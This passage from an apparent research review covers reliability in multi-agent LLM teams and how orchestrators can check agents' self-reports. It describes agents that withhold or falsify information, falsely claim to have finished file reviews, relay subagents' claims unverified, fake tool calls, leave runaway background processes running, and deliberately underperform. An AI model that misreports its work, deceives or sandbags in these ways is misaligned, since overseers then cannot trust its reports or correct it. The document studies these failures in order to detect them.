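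Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes:

- **Explicit policy:** the prompt told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- **Small reward:** an agent earned \$1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- **Limited visibility:** agents no longer saw one another's earnings, public system messages or their own past reasoning.

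| Model | Tasks completed, baseline | Explicit policy | Small reward | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

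According to Yadav and colleagues, rewards help models that withhold information, while explicit policies help those that struggle to carry out the work. This fits o3, whose output nearly tripled with the reward. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also classed as withholding, gained more from the policy. With the reward, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and submitted 77% of ready tasks, up from 45%. Much of o3's improvement may therefore have come from better execution.

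The explicit policy, which a developer can write in three sentences, was the only change that didn't lower any model's average output. The effect of limited visibility is harder to interpret because it removed the agents' own past reasoning along with the comparison of earnings. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) changed only what agents knew about one another. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions, and success on cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%. Hiding the family labels prevented this.

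### Newer models and costly help

Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a chance to help each other without telling them to. Five copies of a model each tried to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions from a few test points. The copies shared a message board, but the researchers scored each one only on its own predictions.

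Stronger models generally posted more messages to the board. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 35 per run and Gemini 4 Argon about 29, and Argon's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1 when the board was available. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing, although every agent could collect data that would have helped the others.

In another version, the researchers replaced the board with a file in which a fictitious agent asked for data. Of 150 GPT-6 Luna agents, 149 found the request and none replied. Some Claude Fable 5.1 agents considered the request irrelevant, possibly untrustworthy or incompatible with their limit on test points. Other agents thought sharing would not raise their own scores, and one GPT-5.6 Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so. The requesting agent would have seen the same lack of reply in each case.

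Some models help less when helping has a price. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent could answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost $k$ to discover a danger facing another agent. Helping secured a team reward of 1, of which the helper received a share $\alpha$. It therefore paid the helper only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

When helping had a cost of 0.10, an agent gained from it only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff.

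Training may also make agents more forthcoming. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that agents shared more of their private information after training that rewarded them for giving and requesting useful facts.

### Strategic silence

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents planned to withhold information. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food and water in a simulated settlement for ten rounds, each seeing only its own region. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then acted. In 50 games, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In another 50, each had the goal of collecting the most resources, and in a further 50 the goals were mixed.

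The researchers compared each message with what its sender had observed, and a language model judge compared each plan with what the agent then did. If an agent planned to withhold something and sent no message, the judge counted that as planned deception. A message counted as an omission only if it denied that anything notable had happened, so an agent that mentioned new water but left out a coming drought counted as truthful. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes the full method.

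| Measure | Shared goal | Competing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable messages that were deceptive | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Agents' turns with planned deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Share of those turns with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 92.9% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Agents with a shared goal seldom planned to withhold anything. More often, they made unplanned false claims, for example about resources in places they had never visited.

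These figures limit how much of the silence could have been planned. Each set of games had 2,000 turns (50 × 10 × 4). Agents with a shared goal sent 1,724 messages, so they were silent on at least 276 turns. On about 58 turns, they planned deception but sent no deceptive message. Planned withholding therefore explains at most 21% of their silences and, by the same calculation, at most 39% of competing agents' silences. The judge could detect only intentions that agents wrote down, so the true shares may be higher, and other models may behave differently.

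Even when agents share a goal, an orchestrator can't safely assume that a silent agent is unable to help, or that it is hiding something. The orchestrator could require every agent to reply each round, even if only to say "I found nothing", because it can check a statement against later evidence. In Shi's experiments with compulsory announcements, planned deception took the form of false announcements. Requiring replies may therefore replace some silences with lies, but the lies are easier to expose.

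### The ratchet effect

People sometimes understate their ability because good performance brings harder targets. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a shop pays a company a bonus for every month in which its agent completes more refunds than in any earlier month. The agent's record is 60, but it could complete 100. If it completes 100 now, the company earns one bonus and can never earn another. If it completes 61, then 62, and so on up to 100, the company earns 40 bonuses.

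*The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) cites workplace studies from 1931 onwards in which employees held back output to influence what their firm believed. In an experiment with people, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2008) found that workers held back substantially, but that this nearly disappeared when either employers or workers had to compete.

No published experiment appears to have observed the ratchet effect between AI agents. To show it, an agent would need to expect that today's results will affect its later targets, and to care about those targets. Many agents start each job with no memory of the last one. But the company that owns an agent has a lasting interest in those targets, so it might set the agent to work below its capacity or publish a cautious capability report. The shop could remove this incentive by committing to a fixed target for a long period.

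Models have also deliberately underperformed on tests in some experiments. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should allow for worker agents whose goals differ from their supervisor's.

### Refusals that look like inability

An agent that replies "I can't help with these bank statements" may be unable to read scans, or its owner may forbid it to handle customers' bank details. If it can't read scans, the orchestrator should try another agent. If a policy forbids the work, the orchestrator should ask whoever set the policy or find an agent with permission. Passing the statements to any agent that will accept them could defeat the purpose of the policy.

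Counting refusals as failures distorts an agent's record. Suppose a coding agent completes 8 of the 10 tasks it attempts and declines 5 others on policy grounds. Its logged success rate would be 8 out of 15, or 53%. A spreadsheet agent with a 60% success rate would then look better, so the coding agent would stop receiving even the tasks it is allowed to do.

A typed failure message of the kind Prakash proposes could include the reason for the failure, but that reason would be another self-report. The orchestrator can test it by changing the conditions. If the agent completes the task once its owner gives permission or offers a small reward, it already had the ability. If it still declines, the orchestrator can't tell whether the agent is unable or unwilling to do the task.

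## False reports of finished work and how errors spread through a team

If an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, the orchestrator moves on, and other agents may rely on work that nobody did. If the agent had declined the task, the orchestrator would at least know that the work still needed doing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents falsely report finished work when they review large sets of files. Its test, OverclaimBench, compares each agent's final report with a log of what the agent read.

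### Reviews that skipped files

All five tasks in OverclaimBench were feasible, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review a company's cloud set-up, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, or turn a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task contained between 100 and 519 files. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit a whole task in its context, so none had to skip files for lack of room.

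Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if at least one line found in no other file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

A judge model then compared the reports from these runs with the lists of unread files. In 152 runs, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. In the other 622 (80.4%), the report was misleading, because the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention that its review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no response.

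| Coverage and final report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Some of every file read | 366 | 32.4% |
| Files unread, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |
| Files unread, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Files unread, full review claimed | 409 | 58.2% |

If the agents presented every complete review as complete, an orchestrator that saw only the reports would find 988 reviews with no admitted gap. Only 366 of these (37%) covered every file.

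The share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of Opus's misleading reports were explicit false claims. Grok 4.6 made such claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Counting only false claims would therefore make Grok look far more honest than Opus, although Opus disclosed its gaps more often.

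These rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false reports, so they made the sets larger and spread the evidence for each defect across connected files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

### What the missed defects show

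Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read some of every file (58.2% against 32.4%). Unread text, not the false claim itself, explains most of the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. The ratio also pools five tasks that differed in how much the agents read and how hard the defects were to spot, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

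Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to detect. But an orchestrator that knows about a gap can send the work back or give the unread files to another agent, while one that receives a false claim has no reason to look again.

The orchestrator could compare the files it assigned with the tool logs, as OverclaimBench does. This check doesn't require a model's judgment, and it works whether the agent misreported deliberately or carelessly. It would not catch everything, since even agents that had read some of every file missed a third of the defects. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent had read less than half of the text.

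The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Why agents claim work they did not do

An agent that overstates its chance of success may just be wrong about the future. But in OverclaimBench, an agent working alone had its own tool calls in context when it wrote its report, so it could have checked which files it had opened.

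Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Training may have rewarded false reports of finished work because the graders couldn't tell them from true ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. In that case, training would never have taught them the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

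Some evidence suggests that graders are to blame. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the reviews were feasible and the models may have learned to admit failure only when a task is impossible.

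### Requiring or forbidding subagents

If agents skip files because a review is long and tedious, dividing it among several agents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six of the models in another 1,200 runs of the same five tasks. They prompted the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half. Every agent complied. They counted a file as read if the main agent or a subagent had read a line that appeared only in that file.

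The next table gives results per 100 runs, first without subagents and then with them. The counts of complete and misleading reviews are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Complete reviews | Misleading reports | Planted defects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 → 43 | 45 → 48 | 27.7% → 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 → 94 | 21 → 5 | 69.7% → 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 → 78 | 37 → 22 | 54.7% → 75.7% |
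| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 → 78 | 58 → 20 | 44.7% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 → 36 | 70 → 64 | 41.3% → 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 → 76 | 45 → 24 | 61.7% → 82.7% |
| Average | 43 → 67.5 | 46 → 30.5 | 49.9% → 69.6% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough for every model. The average share of the text that agents read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of defects they reported rose by about 20 percentage points.

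Smyth and colleagues nevertheless conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase was statistically significant for the Claude models, while the GPT models stayed above 90% in both conditions.

This increase doesn't have to mean that any agent became less honest. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the number of admitted gaps fell from 66 to 12. Subagents may have completed many of the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap, so a smaller share of the remaining incomplete reviews included an admission. If we again assume that agents presented every complete review as complete, delegation helped readers who had only the reports, because the share of reports with no admitted gap that were accurate rose from 48%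 to 69%.

The kind of misleading report also changed. Explicit false claims fell from 207 to 98, but unmentioned gaps rose from 69 to 85. A main agent that receives only summaries from its subagents may not know that one of them skipped a file, so it could fail to mention the gap without contradicting anything in its own context. The judge scored only the final report, so the experiment can't show whether a subagent misinformed the main agent or the main agent left out something it had learned.

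These two possibilities need different remedies. If the subagents hide gaps in their work, the orchestrator's software should collect their logs as well as their summaries. If the subagents admit the gaps but the main agent leaves them out, a required field for unread files might be enough.

### Passing a claim upward

Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. Before publishing the model's *System Card* (2026), the company asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal records. The review noted that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

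Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse teams of agents. It gave no rate, so this is evidence that unverified relaying happens, but not a measure of how often.

The same document shows how such a claim can originate. In one training episode, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a cube-folding puzzle and called it a guess in its private reasoning, but its reply explained the choice as if it had traced the lines across the folded faces. In another episode, it decided to trust a program after a brief mental check and submitted it without running it. If a subagent had sent either answer to an orchestrator, the orchestrator would have received what looked like finished work, without the private reasoning that showed otherwise.

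Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. This would reduce false reports from subagents. But an orchestrator can describe its own work honestly and still pass on another agent's false claim, so the result doesn't show that orchestrators have become less likely to repeat the false claims they receive.

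A relayed claim can also lose its source, as the contract reviews in EAIR did. The online shop's database agent might skip the scanned statements but report that it has matched every refund. If the orchestrator repeats this in its summary, the shop's owner may assume that the orchestrator checked it.

### Reports that contradicted the state of the system

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes several cases outside a benchmark of agents falsely reporting that they had finished a task. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had their own email accounts, storage and control of a server. Most of the false reports went to people, but one seems to have reached another agent.

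A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, because the reset had only cut off Ash's access to its mail.

Ash then described the episode on a social network for AI agents. The next day, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted" the password. The other agent had apparently accepted that the deletion took place. The false report could have spread without anyone lying, since Ash may have believed that the reset had worked.

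In another case, a researcher asked Ash to remove people's names from its memory. Ash removed them from its files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in its conversation context. On a third occasion, Ash responded to a request to monitor a file by starting two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the set-up was complete. That report was accurate about what Ash had done, but it left out that the programs would keep using the owner's computing resources.

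Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can occur, so their cases don't measure how often they do. The cases show why an orchestrator should check the result directly. Searching the mailbox would have immediately shown that the first report was false, while asking Ash for more detail might have produced only a longer account of the reset.

### Rechecking ten claimed fixes

Such checks can be automated when an agent claims to have changed a program. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried this on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents contribute to a shared store of solved problems. A coordinating agent receives bug reports, proposes changes to the platform's code, and tells all the other agents which fixes have passed its own check. Lei and Lei found ten separate claims about changes to particular files in 179 announcements made over six weeks,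 then searched the code for each change.

| Check | Claims that passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The named file had been modified at or after the time of the announcement | 7 |
| The change was in the named file | 6 |
| The change was somewhere in the searched code | 8 |
| The announcement gave enough detail for another agent to check it | 8 |

The check on modification times is a poor test because an agent normally fixes a file before it announces the fix. An honest claim would fail the check if nobody modified the file afterwards.

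The search for the change itself is more informative, but the four failures are less serious than they appear. Two of the changes were in a different file from the one named, and a third was in a file with the right name but in a directory the search did not cover. Lei and Lei could not reproduce their verdict on the fourth, because the expected text was in the named file. The text was therefore found somewhere in all ten cases, and none clearly shows an invented fix, although the paper's abstract raises that possibility.

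A wrong location can still do harm. If the agent put a security check in the wrong file, the code that needs protection may not have it, while the other agents believe it does. If the agent only wrote down the wrong file name, the program is safe, but anyone verifying the fix will look in the wrong place. Lei and Lei could not tell which had happened. They also did not run the code, so a change that passed the search might not work.

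Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate. If they were a random sample of the coordinating agent's claims, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the named file would run from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei call the ten a census because they are the only claims of this kind in the records they searched, but the count is complete only for one agent on one platform. Lei and Lei also operate that agent and checked the claims themselves. The study is more useful for showing that rules can test an announcement without asking the agent whether it told the truth.

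### How errors accumulate

Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. Suppose the online shop's accounts pass through five agents in turn, each of which does its step correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any uncorrected error spoils the accounts, the chance that the accounts are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%.$$

Now add a check after each step that catches and corrects 80% of errors. Only a fifth of the errors survive, so each step goes wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance rises to $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$. In general, if each of $n$ steps goes wrong with probability $p$ and the check corrects a share $d$ of the errors, the chance of a correct result is

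$$\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

The value of $d$ depends on what the orchestrator checks. If it reads only each agent's completion report, it catches only the errors that agents admit. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted about one in five incomplete reviews. The next table applies that share to the shop's accounts as an illustration.

| Steps | No check | Check that relies on admissions ($d = 0.2$) | Check of the work itself ($d = 0.8$) |
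|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% | 82% |

If the orchestrator catches 80% of errors and stops the job each time instead of correcting the error, about 82% of the five-step jobs reach the end, and about 95% of those are right. The shop avoids most of the bad accounts, but nearly one job in five is left unfinished. The approval agent in EAIR likewise stopped most of the contracts whose warning had disappeared.

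In theory, a single check at the end would do at least as well as checking every step. If it caught and fully repaired 80% of faulty accounts, 95% of the five-step jobs would end correctly. For 20-step jobs, the figure would be 87%, compared with 82% when every step is checked. In practice, an early mistake is usually harder to find in a finished set of accounts than in the step where it arose, and repairing it may mean repeating all the later steps. The choice depends on whether the final check can catch and repair 80% of faulty accounts.

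The same arithmetic applies when an orchestrator combines claims. If ten subagents each report that they have checked their part, and each report is 95% likely to be true, the whole job has been checked only about 60% of the time.

### When errors are not independent

The calculation changes if all the agents run on one model, because they may fail on the same jobs. In the extreme case, the model fails at every step on one set of accounts in twenty and handles the rest perfectly. Each agent is still right 95% of the time, but the whole chain is now right 95% of the time too, instead of 77%. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain without checks more reliable than it would be if the agents' errors were independent.

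Checks are less reliable when the checker runs on the same model as the worker, because it may miss the same errors. Suppose each of five steps has a 5% chance of an error, and half of all errors come from a blind spot that the worker and checker share. If the check catches 80% of the other errors but none of these, it catches 40% overall. The chance that all five steps end up correct is then $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$, compared with 95% if the check caught 80% of all errors. A second checker on the same model would help only with errors outside the shared blind spot.

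The proof review in OverclaimBench illustrates how a blind spot could work. Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the faulty proof and asked for its approval. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step with the condition that the standard argument requires, although the file contained a weaker one, and then said it had checked the proof line by line. A second copy of the model might supply the same missing condition. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of the reports, not as an established mechanism. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, reviewers on the same model as the worker also rated most failed patches as likely to succeed.

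Using a different model for the check would reduce this problem only if that model makes different errors. A test suite or a comparison with bank records has an advantage because it doesn't depend on a model finding the answer plausible.

Errors also stop being independent when agents repeat one another's statements. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. The error moved along chains of agents one step at a time. Where agents had several neighbours, repeated exposure made them more likely to accept it.

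Suppose one mention of a false statement convinces an agent 30% of the time. If three colleagues mention it and each mention independently has the same effect, the chance rises to $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$. Their agreement would be good evidence if each had checked the facts, but all three got the statement from one source.

### Error amplification by team structure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of AI agents whose work was checked with teams whose work was not. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that included financial analysis, software repairs and planning in Minecraft. In independent teams, agents worked without contact and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the work and cross-checked the results before combining them.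 They also tested teams whose members debated one another, and hybrids with both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers.

The best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues call this trace-level amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. It could not have reached 17 here, because the single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks. The table lists task-level amplification, calculated from average success rates.

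| Arrangement | Average success rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Debating team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put task-level amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. By either calculation, amplification is far smaller at the task level than at the trace level. Higher trace-level amplification also did not always mean fewer solved tasks, since the debating teams had more of it than the centralised ones but solved slightly more tasks. In the paper's statistical model of performance, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own once the model included other features of the teams.

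A separate count of factual errors gives better evidence that checking helps. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. The teams that checked still completed no more tasks on average than single agents, perhaps because coordination took effort that a single agent could spend on the task.

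*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a mathematical limit on error amplification. It assumes that agents work on separate parts of a job, that their errors are independent, and that one uncorrected error ruins the result. A team of $n$ agents can then fail at most $n$ times as often as a single agent. If five agents each fail 5% of the time, the team fails 22.6% of the time, or about 4.5 times as often as one agent. If an orchestrator corrects 80% of the errors, the ratio falls to about 1.

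This limit supports the idea that central checking curbs the spread of errors, but it does not confirm the measurements. Kim and colleagues used teams of at most four agents in their main experiments, so a ratio of 17.2 would exceed the limit if it measured the same thing. *From Spark to Fire* doesn't settle the matter either, because it tracked how many agents adopted one planted error, not how often teams failed.

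A central orchestrator helps with some tasks and hurts with others. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, they scored 50.3% lower. In one example, the orchestrator had separate agents look up a recipe, check the inventory and make the item, although a single agent could do everything in three turns. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did worse than independent ones, despite the extra checking.

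The comparison also can't isolate the value of the check, because the orchestrator divided up the work and gave the workers further rounds. Using a stronger orchestrator is not necessarily the best way to improve a team. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on a web-search benchmark, strong workers under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak workers under a strong one.

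## Track records and public registries as checks on self-reports

Checking finished work also produces a record of which agents succeeded, which an orchestrator can use to judge the next capability report. The self-knowledge cards in MarketBench showed agents their own records and left them to revise their forecasts. An orchestrator can also calculate the revisions itself from those records.

### Combining a forecast with past results

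Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, tested this with three GPT-4 agents whose instructions made them specialists in reasoning, retrieval and coding. The system stores each agent's success rate on five kinds of task. Each new task goes through these steps:

1. A dispatcher gives the task to the next agent in turn, whatever the task is about.
2. The agent states its confidence. The system then calculates a score of 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate on that kind of task.
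3. The agent does the task if its score is at least 0.5. If the two numbers differ by more than 0.3, this threshold rises by 0.2 times the difference.
4. If the score is too low, the other two agents calculate theirs, and the higher scorer gets the task if it reaches 0.5. If neither does, all three agents answer and the system takes a weighted vote.
5. Once the answer has a grade, the system moves the stored success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

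Suppose an agent states 0.9 and has completed 6 of 10 earlier tasks of the same kind. With a weight of 0.6 on the self-report and 0.4 on the track record, its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The difference of 0.3 between the self-report and the track record is too small to raise the threshold, so the agent keeps the task.

Stated confidence has so much weight that a poor record rarely overrules it. An agent that states 0.9 keeps the task unless its past success rate is below about 23%. The online shop's database agent, which states 0.9 but succeeds half the time, would score 0.74, above the threshold of 0.58. The coding agent would score 0.77, but the system compares the two only if the first agent scores below the threshold, so if the refunds went to the database agent first, they would stay there.

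An agent that understates its ability can also lose work under the rule for disagreements. If an agent states 0.4 but has succeeded 80% of the time, its score is 0.56. That would normally be enough, but the gap of 0.4 between its claim and its record raises the threshold to 0.58, so the system offers the task to other agents.

### When the record no longer applies

The score gives a success rate from ten tasks the same weight as one from a thousand. An alternative is to count the forecast as a fixed number of results and combine it with the real ones. If a forecast of 0.9 counts as five results and the agent succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks, the estimate is (0.9 × 5 + 6) / 15 = 0.70. The next table compares the two methods when circumstances change.

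| Situation | Past results that count | MetaCogAgent's score | Estimate that counts results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same kind of task | 6 of 10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Updated model, old results count half | 3 of 5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| New kind of task | None | 0.74, if the stored rate starts at 0.5 | 0.90 |

MetaCogAgent doesn't record which version of a model produced the results, so its score stays the same after an update. If the update cut the agent's success rate to 30% and the agent still stated 0.9, its score would settle at about 0.66, above the 0.62 threshold, and it would usually keep these tasks. Wang and Shu acknowledge that changing abilities remain a problem.

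The other method discounts old results, but it makes the orchestrator rely more on the self-report when it knows least. For a new kind of task, the orchestrator uses the self-reported 0.9 unchanged. A safer starting point would be the agent's forecast minus its usual overstatement, or its success rate on the most similar tasks.

### What MetaCogAgent's record contributed

Wang and Shu used 700 tasks that GPT-4 had written and two people had checked. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

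| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 61.8% |
| One agent does everything | 65.3% |
| Keywords decide which agent gets the task | 70.2% |
| AutoGen, a framework in which agents converse | 73.7% |
| All three agents vote on every task | 77.1% |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4% |
| MetaCogAgent, success rates never updated | 79.2% |
| MetaCogAgent, no stated confidence | 78.1% |
| MetaCogAgent, no delegation | 77.3% |
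| MetaCogAgent, fixed confidence instead of self-assessment | 75.6% |

Updating the success rates added 3.2 percentage points, so the track record explains only a small part of the lead over simpler arrangements. Each figure comes from a single run. If the two runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Wang and Shu did not test the rule for disagreements separately.

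Much of the remaining improvement is hard to explain. Without delegation, each agent does whatever the dispatcher gives it, which sounds the same as taking turns. Yet the version without delegation scored 77.3%, while taking turns scored 61.8%. The version without delegation may have kept the fallback vote, since its score was about the same as that of voting on every task. If so, much of MetaCogAgent's advantage could come from voting.

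The paper's count of model calls has a similar problem. Wang and Shu report 1,382 calls, 5% fewer than AutoGen. But their algorithm needs a self-assessment and an answer for each of the 700 tasks, and two more assessments for each of the 218 tasks that agents delegated. That makes at least 1,836 calls, so the reported total must leave out or combine some of them.

The system learned from correct answers or a GPT-4 judge's grades, not from the agents' own completion reports.

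### Correcting forecasts before an auction

MetaCogAgent stores how often an agent succeeded but not what it had forecast, so its records can't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Suppose an agent succeeded on 6 of 10 tasks and now states 0.9 confidence on a new one. If it also stated 0.9 before each earlier task, it was overconfident, and its 0.9 on the new task should be read as closer to 60%. If it stated 0.6 because the earlier tasks were hard, its forecasts were accurate, and its 0.9 on the new task may be accurate too.

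*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) uses past forecasts as well as past results. A planner splits a question into at most four steps and merges closely linked ones. Each candidate model then states its confidence on each resulting piece, and Agora corrects these forecasts before comparing them.

Agora bases its first correction on public benchmarks with known answers. It groups similar tasks, rescales the forecasts in each group, and replaces each forecast with the success rate observed at that level of confidence. In the example where the agent always stated 0.9, the corrected forecast would be 0.6.

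The second correction adapts to new results. If $p$ is the forecast after the first correction, Agora uses

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the forecast doesn't change. After each graded result, Agora adjusts $a$ and $b$ slightly so that the formula would have predicted that result better. With a step size of 0.1, for example, one failure would lower a later forecast of 0.60 to about 0.58.

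The work goes to the model with the highest value of

$$(p')^{\gamma} - \beta \times \text{cost},$$

where cost combines price and speed, $\gamma$ is at most 1, and $\beta$ sets how much cost matters. This is an auction only in the sense that the highest bid wins. Nobody pays or receives anything, so the rule gives no reason to report honestly. A company that knew about the correction could have its agent start exaggerating after Agora had learned from its honest forecasts.

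Zhou, Leonardis and Feng compared Agora with single models, trained routers, and cascades, which run a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. Each test used two candidate models.

| Benchmark | Better single model | Auction with raw forecasts | Auction with corrected forecasts | Best router or cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.5% |
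| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% | 45.6% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% | 54.6% |

With raw forecasts, the auction did worse than the better single model on four of the five benchmarks. Correcting the forecasts improved every result by 2.1 to 10 points. This is stronger evidence for using past results than MetaCogAgent provides, though the gain on AIME is one problem out of 30.

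On MMLU-Pro, other parts of the system also helped. Splitting the questions into steps raised a single model's score from 68.1% to 70.0%. The auction reached 70.7% without live updates and 71.9% with them. Those updates used the correct answers, so the result in the table appears to include feedback that most orchestrators wouldn't have. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng recommend live updates only where a reliable check, such as a software test, can grade the work.

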